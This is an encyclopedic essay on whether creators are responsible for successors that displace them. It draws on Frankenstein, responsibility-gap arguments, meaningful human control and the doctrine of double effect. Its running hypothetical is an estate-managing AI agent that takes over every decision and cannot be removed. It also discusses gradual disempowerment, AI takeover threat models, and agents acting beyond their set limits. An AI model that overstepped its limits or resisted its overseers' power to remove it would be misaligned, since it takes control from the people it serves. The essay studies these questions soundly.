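# Moral responsibility of creators who build successors that could displace them

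## What it means to be responsible for one's own displacement

Moral responsibility for a successor concerns what a creator is answerable for after deliberately making an agent that may take their place. The creator may be a person, a group or an artificial agent. A successor is a created agent that can take over its creator's position, powers or resources, and displacement is the creator's loss of these to it. Artificial intelligence is the main modern case, but most of the ideas used to discuss it come from ordinary moral philosophy about when blame is fair, which risks one person may impose on another, and what makers owe to the beings they make. Unusually, the creator who causes the loss is also among those who suffer it.

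Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* presents most of the problem in a single evening. Victor Frankenstein has made a living creature and fled from him, and the creature has since killed Victor's young brother. The creature promises that if Victor makes him a female companion, the two of them will leave Europe and keep away from people for good. Victor agrees, but on a remote Orkney island, with the second body half finished, he stops to consider what he is doing.

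Victor Frankenstein does not know what the character of the creature's mate would be, and she might turn out far more malignant than the creature. He has sworn to hide in deserts, but she would be able to reason for herself and might refuse to keep "a compact made before her creation". The two might also loathe each other. If they did get on, they would want children, and their descendants might threaten mankind's survival. Victor asks, "Had I right, for my own benefit, to inflict this curse upon everlasting generations?" He then tears the mate's body to pieces while the creature watches at the window.

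Nearly every step in this reasoning concerns what might happen. When Victor weighs the matter alone, he does not claim that the companion would be dangerous, only that he cannot tell, and he treats that as reason enough not to make her. (When he argues with the creature afterwards, he speaks as if her wickedness were certain.) The phrase "for my own benefit" adds a second objection, that he would be protecting himself from the creature's threats by endangering people not yet born. He would be easier to excuse if he took the same gamble to save a stranger's life, although later generations would face the same danger.

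The companion complicates things further because she would be able to think, so if she broke the bargain and did harm, some of the blame might be hers. Victor also has a promise to keep to the creature, whom he had already wronged by abandoning him. Shelley's epigraph for the 1818 edition is a line from Milton in which Adam reproaches God: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay". Some hours after Victor destroys the companion, the creature returns and tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master; obey!" His mastery is limited. He has taken over neither Victor's house nor his work, and Victor refuses to obey, but he can make Victor miserable and does.

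### Four senses of "responsible"

Victor judges himself several times in the novel, and two of his verdicts look inconsistent. After his brother is murdered and the courts hang an innocent servant for it, he calls himself the true murderer, "not in deed, but in effect". On his deathbed he reviews his past conduct and does not find it blamable. Both verdicts could be true, because "responsible" can mean several things.

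Causal responsibility is the most basic kind of responsibility. Frost can be responsible for a burst pipe in this sense without being to blame. When Victor Frankenstein calls himself the murderer, he is right at least in this sense, since without him there would have been no creature and no killing. Someone is blameworthy if they deserve blame for an act or outcome, as a nurse does who knowingly gives too high a dose. Victor denies at the end of the novel that he is responsible in this second sense.

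A person can also have what the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls "substantive responsibility", which means she must bear an outcome without complaint because she had a fair chance to avoid it. A householder who understands the risk of flooding and can easily afford insurance does nothing wrong by declining it, but if his cellar floods, he has no claim on the neighbours who paid their premiums. *Distributing Responsibility* (Tadros 2020) describes a widespread view on which responsibility affects, among other things, how fair it is for one person to end up worse off than another, and the householder is an example. This may well be the sense that matters most for a displaced creator, since the first thing people are likely to tell her is that she brought her displacement on herself.

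Finally, remedial responsibility is the duty to put a bad situation right, whether or not one is to blame for it. A walker who finds that a stranger's child has fallen through the ice has this duty simply because she is there and can help. Brooks notes that, on David Miller's theory of national responsibility, a nation may have to help another in need even when it neither caused the need nor did anything wrong.

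In practice, a creator can easily be responsible in one of these senses but not another. She can deserve blame for a displacement that she can no longer do anything about, or have a duty to repair one for which nobody could fairly blame her. Even a blameless creator is in a different position from a bystander. *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes* (Adams 2014) defends a kind of responsibility for outcomes that need not be a basis for praise or blame. Adams is concerned less with how others ought to treat someone than with how that person ought to act, given her particular relation to what happened. If Victor Frankenstein were blameless, he would still have reasons to pursue his creature that a passing sailor would not have.

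### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), each is necessary and the two together are sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had enough control or freedom in acting. On one standard reading, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, this means she could have done otherwise. The epistemic or knowledge condition requires that her state of mind was such that others can properly hold her accountable for the act and its consequences.

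Nobody forces Victor to make the first creature, but he has little idea of what he will get. He speaks of a "resistless" impulse, yet he chose the work and kept at it for nearly two years. When he starts on the companion, he is less free because he is working under threats against his family, but he has three years' experience of what such a being can do. If he had finished her, he would have had a stronger claim that he was coerced than he had with the first creature, but a much weaker claim that he didn't know what he was making.

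Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know to be morally responsible for a wrong act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* contrasts a demanding view, on which she must be aware that her conduct is wrong all things considered, with weaker ones, on which she need only believe the act has the features that make it wrong, or merely be capable of becoming aware of them. The difference matters a great deal for creators like Victor Frankenstein, who begins his work expecting that "a new species would bless me as its creator and source". He escapes blame on the demanding view if his enthusiasm is sincere, but he is harder to excuse on the weakest view because he could have asked himself what else the species might do.

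Philosophers also disagree about whether knowledge and control are separate conditions. Some treat knowledge as a part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, and others deny that blame has a separate knowledge condition. The same notes mention Michael Zimmerman's view that the consequences of an act, even foreseen ones, add nothing to the blame a person already deserves for deciding to do wrong. Suppose two creators are equally reckless in building successors, and by luck only one creator is displaced. Zimmerman's view has the odd implication that they are equally blameworthy, because the displacement itself makes no difference to blame.

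The control condition is especially hard to apply to a creator displaced by her successor, because by then she has, by definition, lost much of the control it requires. Simple artifacts do not raise this problem because they keep doing what their designers fixed, which a successor may not. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) describes Powers and Johnson's view that even a speed bump is a kind of moral agent, but that responsibility for what it does lies with the people who gave it its purpose, above all its designers. Some writers conclude that when a creator has lost control of her successor, there can be a responsibility gap, where no one seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for a harm. The usual reply is tracing, which grounds the creator's responsibility in an earlier choice that she did control.

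### What a creator can lose

A village doctor who builds a diagnostic system loses her role when her patients turn to it, but she keeps her savings, her vote and the freedom to take up other work. Losing decision-making power is more serious, because it affects her ability to decide what happens, including what happens to her. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people have it at different levels. The doctor has lost control of her medical practice but still controls her life. Someone else might keep every daily task but no longer be able to choose the purposes behind those tasks.

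Chin and colleagues also argue that disruption alone can make people lose control, without any machine gaining it. Displacement is a narrower notion. A creator whose agent wrecks the accounts has been harmed but not displaced, because nothing has taken her place.

At the far end lies extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate it from two other permanent outcomes, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and they are strict about the boundaries. A catastrophe that kills billions is not extinction if some people survive. A large, healthy and prosperous population may nevertheless have lost all meaningful influence over its future for good. They add that the end of the human species and the end of humanity's prospects are different claims, since some writers allow that successors could carry those prospects on. (Successionism,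 the view that such a replacement would be acceptable or even good, depends on that possibility.)

Displacement can also be sudden or gradual. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which is abrupt and large-scale, with smaller harms that accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how gradual displacement could happen. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Once machines do the work more cheaply, the systems no longer need people, and people's votes and purchases have less effect. The result may be relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, or absolute disempowerment,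 in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

Not everyone finds the slow version convincing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress, and describes one in which people hand over the running of society without ever challenging the systems. That is a fair worry about the forecasts. It also matters for responsibility, because a creator had control exactly when someone could have objected. A gradual displacement offers hundreds of such moments, while a sudden one may offer only one, before the agent goes to work, so the creator has more control in the gradual case. But each handover may be reasonable on its own, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe of accumulated delegation, so the creator may never recognize the one that matters.

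It also matters whether the displacement can be reversed. For Sienicki and Sienicki, delegation alone is not disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. A claim that the loss is permanent needs separate evidence, beyond evidence that it is severe or long-lasting. This seems right, and reversibility also affects moral responsibility, because a creator who can still take back her position is partly responsible for each further day she does not.

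### To whom the creator answers

A creator might be responsible to itself, to other people or to the successor. Responsibility to itself sounds strange, because someone who knowingly gives up her own position has no one to complain to, and many philosophers doubt that a person can wrong herself at all. This is much less puzzling when the creator is a group. If "humanity" builds its successor, a small number of people do the building and nearly everyone else only loses by it, so the apparent duty to oneself is largely a duty to others.

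Other people have the most familiar claim, which is that nobody asked them. The successor has a claim only if it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. It can share the blame only if it is a moral agent. On the standard conception that Brey describes, a moral agent can reason about right and wrong, is expected by others to act accordingly, and is accountable for what it does. A newborn child is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

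If the successor is a moral patient, its creator may owe it more than strangers do. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) contains a remark by Schwitzgebel and Garza that makers of AI would probably have obligations to it "similar to those of parent to child or god to creature". These obligations can conflict with what the creator owes everyone else. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), an imaginary company called OpenMind creates a mind, Emma, for its own purposes. It foresees that it will harm her while making her safe, and it admits that her existence endangers humanity. By creating her, OpenMind may have wronged both Emma and humanity. Victor Frankenstein thinks he can rank the two duties. As he dies, he says that he was bound to see to his creature's happiness, but that his duties to his own species came first because more happiness and misery were at stake.

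### The estate case

Frankenstein's creature never takes over anything that Victor was running, so the novel is a poor model of the more common worry that a successor will take over its creator's role.

A creator builds an agent to run the estate where she and forty tenants live. It sets the rents, orders the repairs and deals with the bank, all better than she did. At first she reads its decisions before approving them, but later she approves them without reading. After three years the agent makes every decision without her, and she cannot remove it.

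She has gradually lost decision-making power and cannot reverse the loss herself. A court, or the forty tenants acting together, might still be able to, in which case the loss is not permanent. She may well be richer than before, so her disempowerment is relative in Kulveit and colleagues' terms. If all she wanted was a well-run estate, she is getting one. But if she changes her mind and decides that the orchard should become a school, she has no way of getting that done.

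She is causally responsible for all of this, but whether she is to blame is harder to settle. In the first year she had control but may not have known where things were heading, and by the third she had lost that control. She seems most likely to be at fault for the approvals she gave in between without reading them. She had three years of chances to avoid her own loss, which weakens any complaint she might make about it. The tenants had no such chances, and she could not give up their claims along with her own. Even if she is blameless, she may owe them a remedy because she knows better than anyone how the agent works. But if she cannot remove it, she may be able to do little more than warn and compensate them.

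The description omits several facts that could change these verdicts. We don't know whether she expected or wanted to lose the estate, whether the agent decided to shut her out or can decide anything, whether it has interests of its own, or whether a neighbour was about to install the same agent next door. We also don't know what the tenants think. If they are better housed than before and would vote to keep the agent, then restoring her position, the obvious remedy for her, would make them worse off.

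## What the creator could foresee and prevent

A woman builds an agent to manage her estate, and by the third year she cannot remove it. When she built it, she could not have predicted which roof it would repair first or whose rent it would raise. If blame requires control and knowledge, she seems to have a good defence, but every displaced creator could use it. The defence can't be right as it stands, because it would excuse a creator who lost all her powers for what her successor did next, but leave one who kept half of them open to blame.

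### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this defence its standard form. It begins with ordinary machines, where people are responsible for what they control. A man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. Sometimes nobody is at fault, as when a technician on Earth is steering a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society treats this as an accident and bears the loss.

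A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, and Matthias argues that this makes cases with nobody at fault much more common:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives in the light of them.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, so they lack this control.
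3. No one else has it either. (Matthias attributes the errors to the machine, but he doesn't propose blaming it.)
4. So for a growing class of machine actions, nobody can fairly bear responsibility.

He adds that giving up such machines is not a realistic option, so the gap will widen.

Most of Matthias's paper defends the claim about prediction. He gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift learns by trial and error while carrying real passengers, so it can't learn without making errors, and its maker has to permit them. Matthias also describes a gradual change in what programmers do. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can find any mistake, but someone who trains a neural network gets a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. In genetic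 programming, a process modelled on evolution produces the software, so the machine in effect programs itself and the programmer becomes what Matthias calls a "creator of software organisms".

Two of Matthias's footnotes matter more for displacement than his main text does. In one, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type without advertising the dangers, but calls that "a different point". In the other, he notes that when society uses an error-prone system to diagnose cancer, it has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. He therefore excuses the maker only for the missed meeting. He leaves open whether she was at fault for making the machine at all, which is the main question when the machine is a successor.

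Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar result by elimination. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers** are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets. And a machine that learns may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.
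- **The commanding officer** accepted a risk by sending the machine, as an officer does who orders long-range artillery fire. Sparrow thinks this is fair for weapons that sometimes miss, but not for a weapon that really chooses its own targets.
- **The machine** could deserve blame only if it made sense to punish it, and punishment requires an offender who can suffer in a way that moves us. Sparrow doubts that any machine will.

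Sparrow thinks that being able to predict what an agent will do isn't enough to control it. Sending a child to kill someone might be more reliable than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the sender does not control what the child does. On this view, even if a creator could predict her successor's behaviour perfectly, there could still be a responsibility gap if the successor's choices were its own. Better forecasting would not close this gap, because the gap depends on whether the successor is a moral agent.

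The comparison with child soldiers does little to excuse anyone, since few people deserve more blame than a commander who arms children. Sparrow himself concludes that deploying such robots would be wrong because nobody could answer for the deaths. An officer who knows this and deploys one anyway is doing something wrong that she fully controls. But there is still nobody responsible for killing these particular soldiers. Sparrow thinks we owe it to our enemies and their grieving relatives to have someone who is, because they are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The forty tenants might want something similar. If the agent raises a tenant's rent and he is told only that somebody was at fault years ago for building it, he still doesn't learn much about who is responsible for the increase or why it happened.

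### Where the critics find control

Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024) sorts the replies by strategy. Some philosophers argue that someone meets the usual conditions for responsibility after all. Others say that nobody is responsible and that we should treat these cases as accidents. A third group would change the conditions.

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) ask whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They think of the agent as running on a table, roughly a list of what to do in each situation. A user sees only the agent's behaviour, while the designer also sees the table and knows whether the agent can alter it. If the agent cannot alter the table, it is following instructions that someone else fixed, however independent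 it looks to its user, and the designer bears full responsibility. They hold that the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility" even if the agent can change every entry in the table, and even if it can learn and form intentions well enough to satisfy one well-known account of artificial moral agency.

An agent can rewrite its table only because its designer chose to leave the table open to changes. The designer is responsible for that choice, but it does not by itself make the designer responsible for every entry the agent later writes. After a thousand rewrites, the designer may know no more about the table's contents than a stranger does.

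Himmelreich (2019) replies to the argument about the commanding officer by denying that commanders lack control over whether the weapon inflicts harm. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control and that a responsibility gap would be a problem. He limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice, at least between deploying the weapon and not deploying it, where only deploying it risks harm. His reply applies well to creators, who can usually choose not to build a successor, but poorly to the third year on the estate, because by then the woman is no longer in command of anything.

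The disagreement is partly about how much control blame requires. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, uses a distinction between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which may be partial or indirect. On this reading, Matthias demands strong control, but weak control is enough for blame. That fits ordinary life fairly well. A headteacher doesn't control what a new teacher says in class, but she decides whom to hire and whether anyone sits in on lessons. If the new teacher bullies the children for a year, the headteacher can't excuse herself by saying she wasn't in the room. It is still an open question how weak control can be before it no longer justifies blame.

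Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, thinks that the nature of a machine doesn't settle who is responsible for it. People choose what to build and which duties come with building it, so a responsibility gap, if one appeared, would result from those choices. Matthias and Sparrow both seem to expect that people will build and use machines they can't control, as if nobody had a choice, and Johnson thinks this misunderstands how technology develops.

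Johnson also collects earlier replies that point to existing practices. Strict liability, for instance, makes people pay for harms they could not control, and some writers hold that answering for a dangerous product is part of being an engineer. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility as the same thing, so these replies answer part of his claim, but they answer less of it where blame is concerned. A court can order a manufacturer to compensate a victim even if the manufacturer did nothing to deserve blame, but this is closer to remedial responsibility. Johnson's point about choice seems to me the stronger objection, because Matthias relies on the claim that we cannot do without such machines, and the owner of the estate ran it herself before she built the agent.

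Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, goes further and holds that responsibility always stays with the people who design machines and delegate authority to them. This conclusion depends largely on Radanliev's definition of moral agency, which excludes artificial systems. But even if a machine cannot be responsible, it doesn't follow that some human is, and Matthias and Sparrow both reject that inference.

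### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers think the problem is less serious than Matthias supposed. Khomkhunsorn lists Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs among those who think ordinary ways of assigning responsibility still work for AI. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) instead places Königs among those who accept that responsibility gaps exist but find them unproblematic.

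On either reading, Königs can answer John Danaher's 2016 worry that people would want to punish someone for the harm a machine had done, would find nobody who deserved it, and might lose trust in the law. Königs replies that sanctions can be justified purely by their future effects. For example, a fine can be justified if it makes later creators more careful, even if the creator who pays it was blameless.

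By 2022 Danaher saw some value in responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, and handing such a choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of making it. This is attractive for someone who must decide which of two patients gets a bed, but much less so when the person spared profits from the machine and others bear the harm.

Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps arise but doubts that they threaten anything worth protecting, because our practices of blame are badly flawed and we have other ways to encourage responsible behaviour. If Gogoshin is right, we should worry less about whether the estate's owner deserves blame and more about what would have made her build the agent differently.

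Part of this dispute is more about responsibility in general than about machines. Oimann and Tollon distinguish philosophers who think responsibility depends on capacities such as control from those who think our practices of holding each other responsible are more fundamental. They found no one who took the practice-based view and also believed in the responsibility gap. A reader who thinks the tenants' resentment, if fitting, could itself help make the owner responsible will probably not be much troubled by Matthias's argument.

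Even so, some harms are nobody's fault. Khomkhunsorn describes a driver who is attentive and within the speed limit when a pedestrian runs into the road. He intends no harm, is neither negligent nor reckless, and the accident is beyond his control. A displaced creator might be in the same position, but to tell, we have to look at what she did beforehand as well as at the day she lost control.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

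A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but we still blame him because he chose to drink and drive. Khomkhunsorn contrasts him with a driver whose drink someone secretly spiked. Both are helpless at the moment of the crash, but only the one who chose to drink could have foreseen the danger. Tracing blame back to an earlier choice therefore requires that the person controlled that choice, that the outcome resulted from it, and that she foresaw the outcome when she chose or could reasonably have been expected to.

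Much depends on how precisely the creator must have foreseen the harm. A drunk driver can foresee that he might hit somebody without knowing whom, and that is enough to blame him. The manufacturer in Matthias's example can likewise foresee that a lift which learns by trial and error will sometimes leave people waiting, even if it can't foresee the executive's missed meeting. Matthias considers such forecasts, for example that 97 per cent of lifts run within one per cent of their best performance, and dismisses them because they don't guarantee against errors. But blame doesn't require a guarantee, since we blame drunk drivers although most drunken journeys probably end without a crash.

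Displacement is easier to foresee than most harms because it is such a general outcome. A creator who hands an agent every decision on an estate can see that she might end up without a say, even if she can't predict any of those decisions.

A more serious objection is that the early choice may have looked harmless. Suppose the agent began as a program that reminded the owner when rents were due. She later let it write to the tenants, then suggest rents, then set them, then pay the builders. Nobody could have expected her to foresee her displacement when she installed a reminder program, so we can't trace blame to that choice. This is the right result, since she was then like the driver with the spiked drink. But tracing needs only one choice, early or late, at which she still had control and could foresee that the agent might displace her. Letting it set the rents and pay the builders seems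 to be such a choice.

The objection is harder to answer if each handover was reasonable on its own, since the estate owner's control may then have shrunk about as fast as her understanding grew. Similarly, if someone takes out fifty small loans that are each affordable but together ruin him, we would normally say he should have added them up. The owner could have asked once a year what she was still able to do without the agent. She is blameless, and tracing fails, if she had no reason to suspect that the handovers added up to anything, but if she suspected it and chose not to look, she is partly responsible for her ignorance.

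### Choosing to build something unpredictable

A creator who designs her successor to be unpredictable still chooses that design, even if she couldn't have found out what the successor would do. Matthias says that the creator of a machine that learns by trial and error must "explicitly permit" its errors. She can control whether she permits them. Similarly, a chemist may have no way to learn what an unknown mixture does except by heating it, but she still decides whether to heat it in a shared building, how much to use and whether to warn the neighbours.

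So choosing to build something is a controlled choice in the ordinary sense even if the thing is unpredictable, provided the creator knows that it is. That doesn't make the choice wrong, since people hire strangers and have children without knowing how either will turn out. In Matthias's cancer example, the programmer deliberately makes the system err towards false alarms because missing a cancer would be worse, and the system is meant for places with no senior pathologist to consult. That gamble looks reasonable. Whether a creator's gamble was reasonable depends on how bad the possible outcomes were, who would suffer them, what the alternatives were and whether she kept some way of stopping what she built. Khomkhunsorn remarks that there is little justification for building systems that we can't control at all, and a creator who leaves herself no way to remove her successor comes close to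 building one.

Creators also have less excuse for failing to foresee a kind of harm once it has happened. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from its conversations with the public, and shut it down within 24 hours because it was producing racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that developers of software that learns from the public have "an additional burden of care". It was foreseeable that some people would try to teach a chatbot to be offensive, though presumably nobody at Microsoft could have predicted the particular messages. After Tay, developers had an actual example of this. Similarly, a developer that has seen its own agents act outside the limits it set for them can't plausibly say it had no warning, even if it can't predict what the next agent will do.

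### Meaningful human control

Tracing is a way to find who is to blame after something has gone wrong, but Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven also made it part of a standard for designing systems, which they call meaningful human control. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to be operating the system when something happens.

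That makes the standard practical for fast or distant machines. Oddly, though, a successor that always responded to its creator's good reasons would satisfy the tracking condition even if she could never remove it. The estate agent may respond this way for years and then stop, and its creator would find out only when she wanted the school and couldn't have it. So for successors, it seems sensible to also require that the creator be able to remove them without their cooperation. Radanliev gives an old example, the Golem of Jewish folklore, a protector whose makers could override it.

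Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, of which the gap in blame is only one, and recommend designing people's roles and institutions, as well as machines, for meaningful human control. Khomkhunsorn thinks the gap in blame is overstated and worries more that people who rely on AI stop seeing its results as their own. This describes the owner of the estate fairly well once she starts approving decisions without reading them, since they no longer feel like hers even though her name is on every one.

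The debate about weapons offers useful terms for the same problem. A person is "in the loop" if the machine needs her approval to act, "on the loop" if she supervises it and can step in, and "out of the loop" if she can do neither. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons with humans out of the loop but accept some of the others under restrictive conditions. The estate's owner is formally in the loop as long as the agent needs her approval, but in practice she is no longer in it once she stops reading what she approves.

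### The estate at three dates

The owner has the most control over the agent when she builds it, although that is also when she knows least about it. She can't predict what rents it will set, and nobody should blame her for that. But she knows that it will learn and that it will take over decisions she now makes, so she can hardly claim that the choice looked harmless. She could give it fixed rules, keep the bank account out of its reach, or make sure that someone can switch it off without its help. If she takes these precautions and the agent defeats them in a way nobody could have expected, she may well be blameless. If she never thinks about removal, she is already at fault, even though nothing bad has happened yet.

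**Release.** By the time she puts the agent in charge, she has presumably tested it and knows more. Her situation is now close to that of Himmelreich's commander, since she can still decide not to use it. She could start it on repairs alone, tell the tenants how to object to a decision, or run the estate without it for a week each year to make sure she still can. She has a stronger reason to take these precautions than when only her own position was at risk, because the tenants are now exposed to the agent's mistakes.

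Chin and colleagues say that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. When the owner stops reading the agent's decisions, she loses the sensing part of the loop. She can still reject any decision, but she no longer knows which ones to reject. She has lost control, but she could regain it at any time by reading what she signs, so her ignorance in this period is a poor excuse.

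**Loss of the power to remove the agent.** She may not notice when she loses this power, since she would find out only by trying to remove the agent. She knows the agent well by now but can't use that knowledge to stop it. From here on, Matthias's argument is correct about her in the sense that she no longer controls what the agent does. Any blame she deserves for its later decisions has to come from her earlier choices, which don't make her responsible for everything it does. She could have foreseen losing her say over the estate, and rents that some tenants couldn't pay. If the agent does something bizarre, such as buying up farmland abroad with the repair fund, she may be to blame for having lost the estate but not for the purchase.

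She still has some choices that are fully hers. She can tell the tenants that she has lost the power to remove the agent, give them the agent's records and support them if they go to court. If she stays silent for another year out of embarrassment, we can blame her for that without tracing it back to an earlier choice.

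## Displacement as an aim, a side effect or a risk

The owner of the estate could have lost it in the same way whatever she intended or expected. She might have wanted nobody on the estate to be able to overrule the agent, been certain this would happen without wanting it, thought it a real possibility and gone ahead, or never thought about it. In each case the agent, the forty tenants, the unread approvals and the outcome would be the same.

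Wanting to lose her own position isn't a fault in itself, since people retire and give land away. How we should judge her depends on why she wants it and what it does to the tenants, who lose the only person they could ask to overrule the agent. If she wants the estate out of her family's hands because her son plans to evict everyone when he inherits, she deserves some praise for trying to protect the tenants, even if the plan is foolish. She deserves a great deal of blame if she is tired of their complaints and wants them to have nobody to complain to, because she then intends their loss.

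An owner who is certain that her tenants will lose their say, but doesn't want them to, usually deserves less blame than one who aims at it, though perhaps not much less. She still chose cheaper repairs over letting them have a say. If the agent happens to treat them better than she did, she deserves little credit unless she built it partly for their sake.

An owner who knowingly takes the risk without justification is reckless. A one in ten chance of losing control is too high if all she gains is a free afternoon each week. If the estate is going bankrupt and the agent is the only way to keep the tenants housed, the same risk may be worth taking, and she might even deserve praise for it.

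The owner who never thinks about displacement is negligent if a reasonable person in her position would have thought about it. She can be at fault even if she didn't believe there was a risk. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Oberdiek argues that if risk were only a matter of what the person believed, we couldn't explain why we fault someone who thinks her conduct is safe but has ignored evidence that it isn't. An owner is in the same position if she has noticed that she no longer understands her own accounts and ignores it. If things turn out well, she was lucky and deserves no praise.

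These states of mind can't be neatly ranked from better to worse. An owner who never thinks about forty people may well be worse than one who takes a small risk with their homes after weeks of worry.

### The doctrine of double effect

Many people think it is worse to aim at a harm than to cause the same harm as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect is a rule about what is permissible, based on this thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who held that killing an attacker in self-defence is permissible if the defender does not intend the death and uses no more force than necessary. In the usual modern example, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians nearby. Under the doctrine, the terror bombing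 is wrong, but the tactical bombing may be permissible.

Joseph Mangan's 1949 version sets four conditions, and an act has to meet all of them:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Suppose the owner wants prompt repairs and lower costs, and is certain that within three years nobody will be able to overrule the agent. Building a program to manage property is harmless enough in itself, and she also meets condition 2 if she would be glad to have the repairs and keep her say. Whether she meets condition 3 depends on where the savings come from. If the agent saves money by finding better builders, she meets it, because the plan would work just as well if someone could overrule the agent. But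 if the savings come from a bank that charges lower interest to estates in which no human can interfere, she fails it, because the plan works only by depriving her and the tenants of a say.

Condition 4 is the hardest for her to meet. Cheaper repairs are hardly a grave enough reason for forty people to permanently lose any say over their homes. The encyclopedia adds that plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to minimise the harm, and Michael Walzer argued that they must accept some extra risk or give up some of the benefit to do so. So an owner who could have kept an off switch by accepting slightly slower repairs fails the test, even if she sincerely regrets the result.

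The doctrine therefore gives creators only a limited defence. A creator who says that she foresaw the displacement but didn't intend it addresses conditions 2 and 3 at most. Her claim also doesn't show that she isn't responsible for the displacement. The encyclopedia lists the inference from lack of intention to lack of responsibility among the common misreadings of the doctrine.

The doctrine covers only harms, so it may not apply to the owner's own loss. When a dying patient agrees that an earlier death would be good for him, the encyclopedia counts hastening it as a benefit. An owner who freely gives up her position may be in a similar situation, but the tenants have not agreed to anything.

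### Describing the aim narrowly

Condition 3 is easy to meet if people may describe their aims as narrowly as they like. The owner with the cheap loan could claim that she intended only to make the agent's decisions final and that the tenants' loss was a side effect, even though a final decision is one that nobody else can overturn. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

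Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking instead whether someone deliberately involves people in something to further her own purpose, and whether they come to harm partly through being involved. She need not intend the harm itself. Suppose a firm has its translators correct a system's drafts until the system no longer needs them. The firm wants the corrections and may not want anyone to lose their job. On Quinn's view, it still harms the translators in the more serious way, because it uses them to bring about their own replacement. A freelance translator who loses her customers to the same system may end up just as poor, but the firm hasn't used her. The firm therefore needs a stronger justification for harming its own translators than for harming the freelancer, though harming them isn't necessarily wrong.

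A drawback of his version is that it also applies to people whom the doctrine traditionally excuses. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends deliberately uses his own body as a shield. If his act is permissible, as nearly everyone thinks, the explanation can't be that his death was only a side effect.

### Whether intention affects permissibility

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon reject the doctrine more completely. Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be absurd to tell him that this depends on his intentions, because he needs to know about the factory, the children and the war, not his own mind. According to the encyclopedia, Scanlon holds that a bad intention doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, though it can explain what was wrong with the person's reasoning.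 On this view, if one owner may build the agent to make repairs cheaper, another may build the same agent hoping to silence her tenants.

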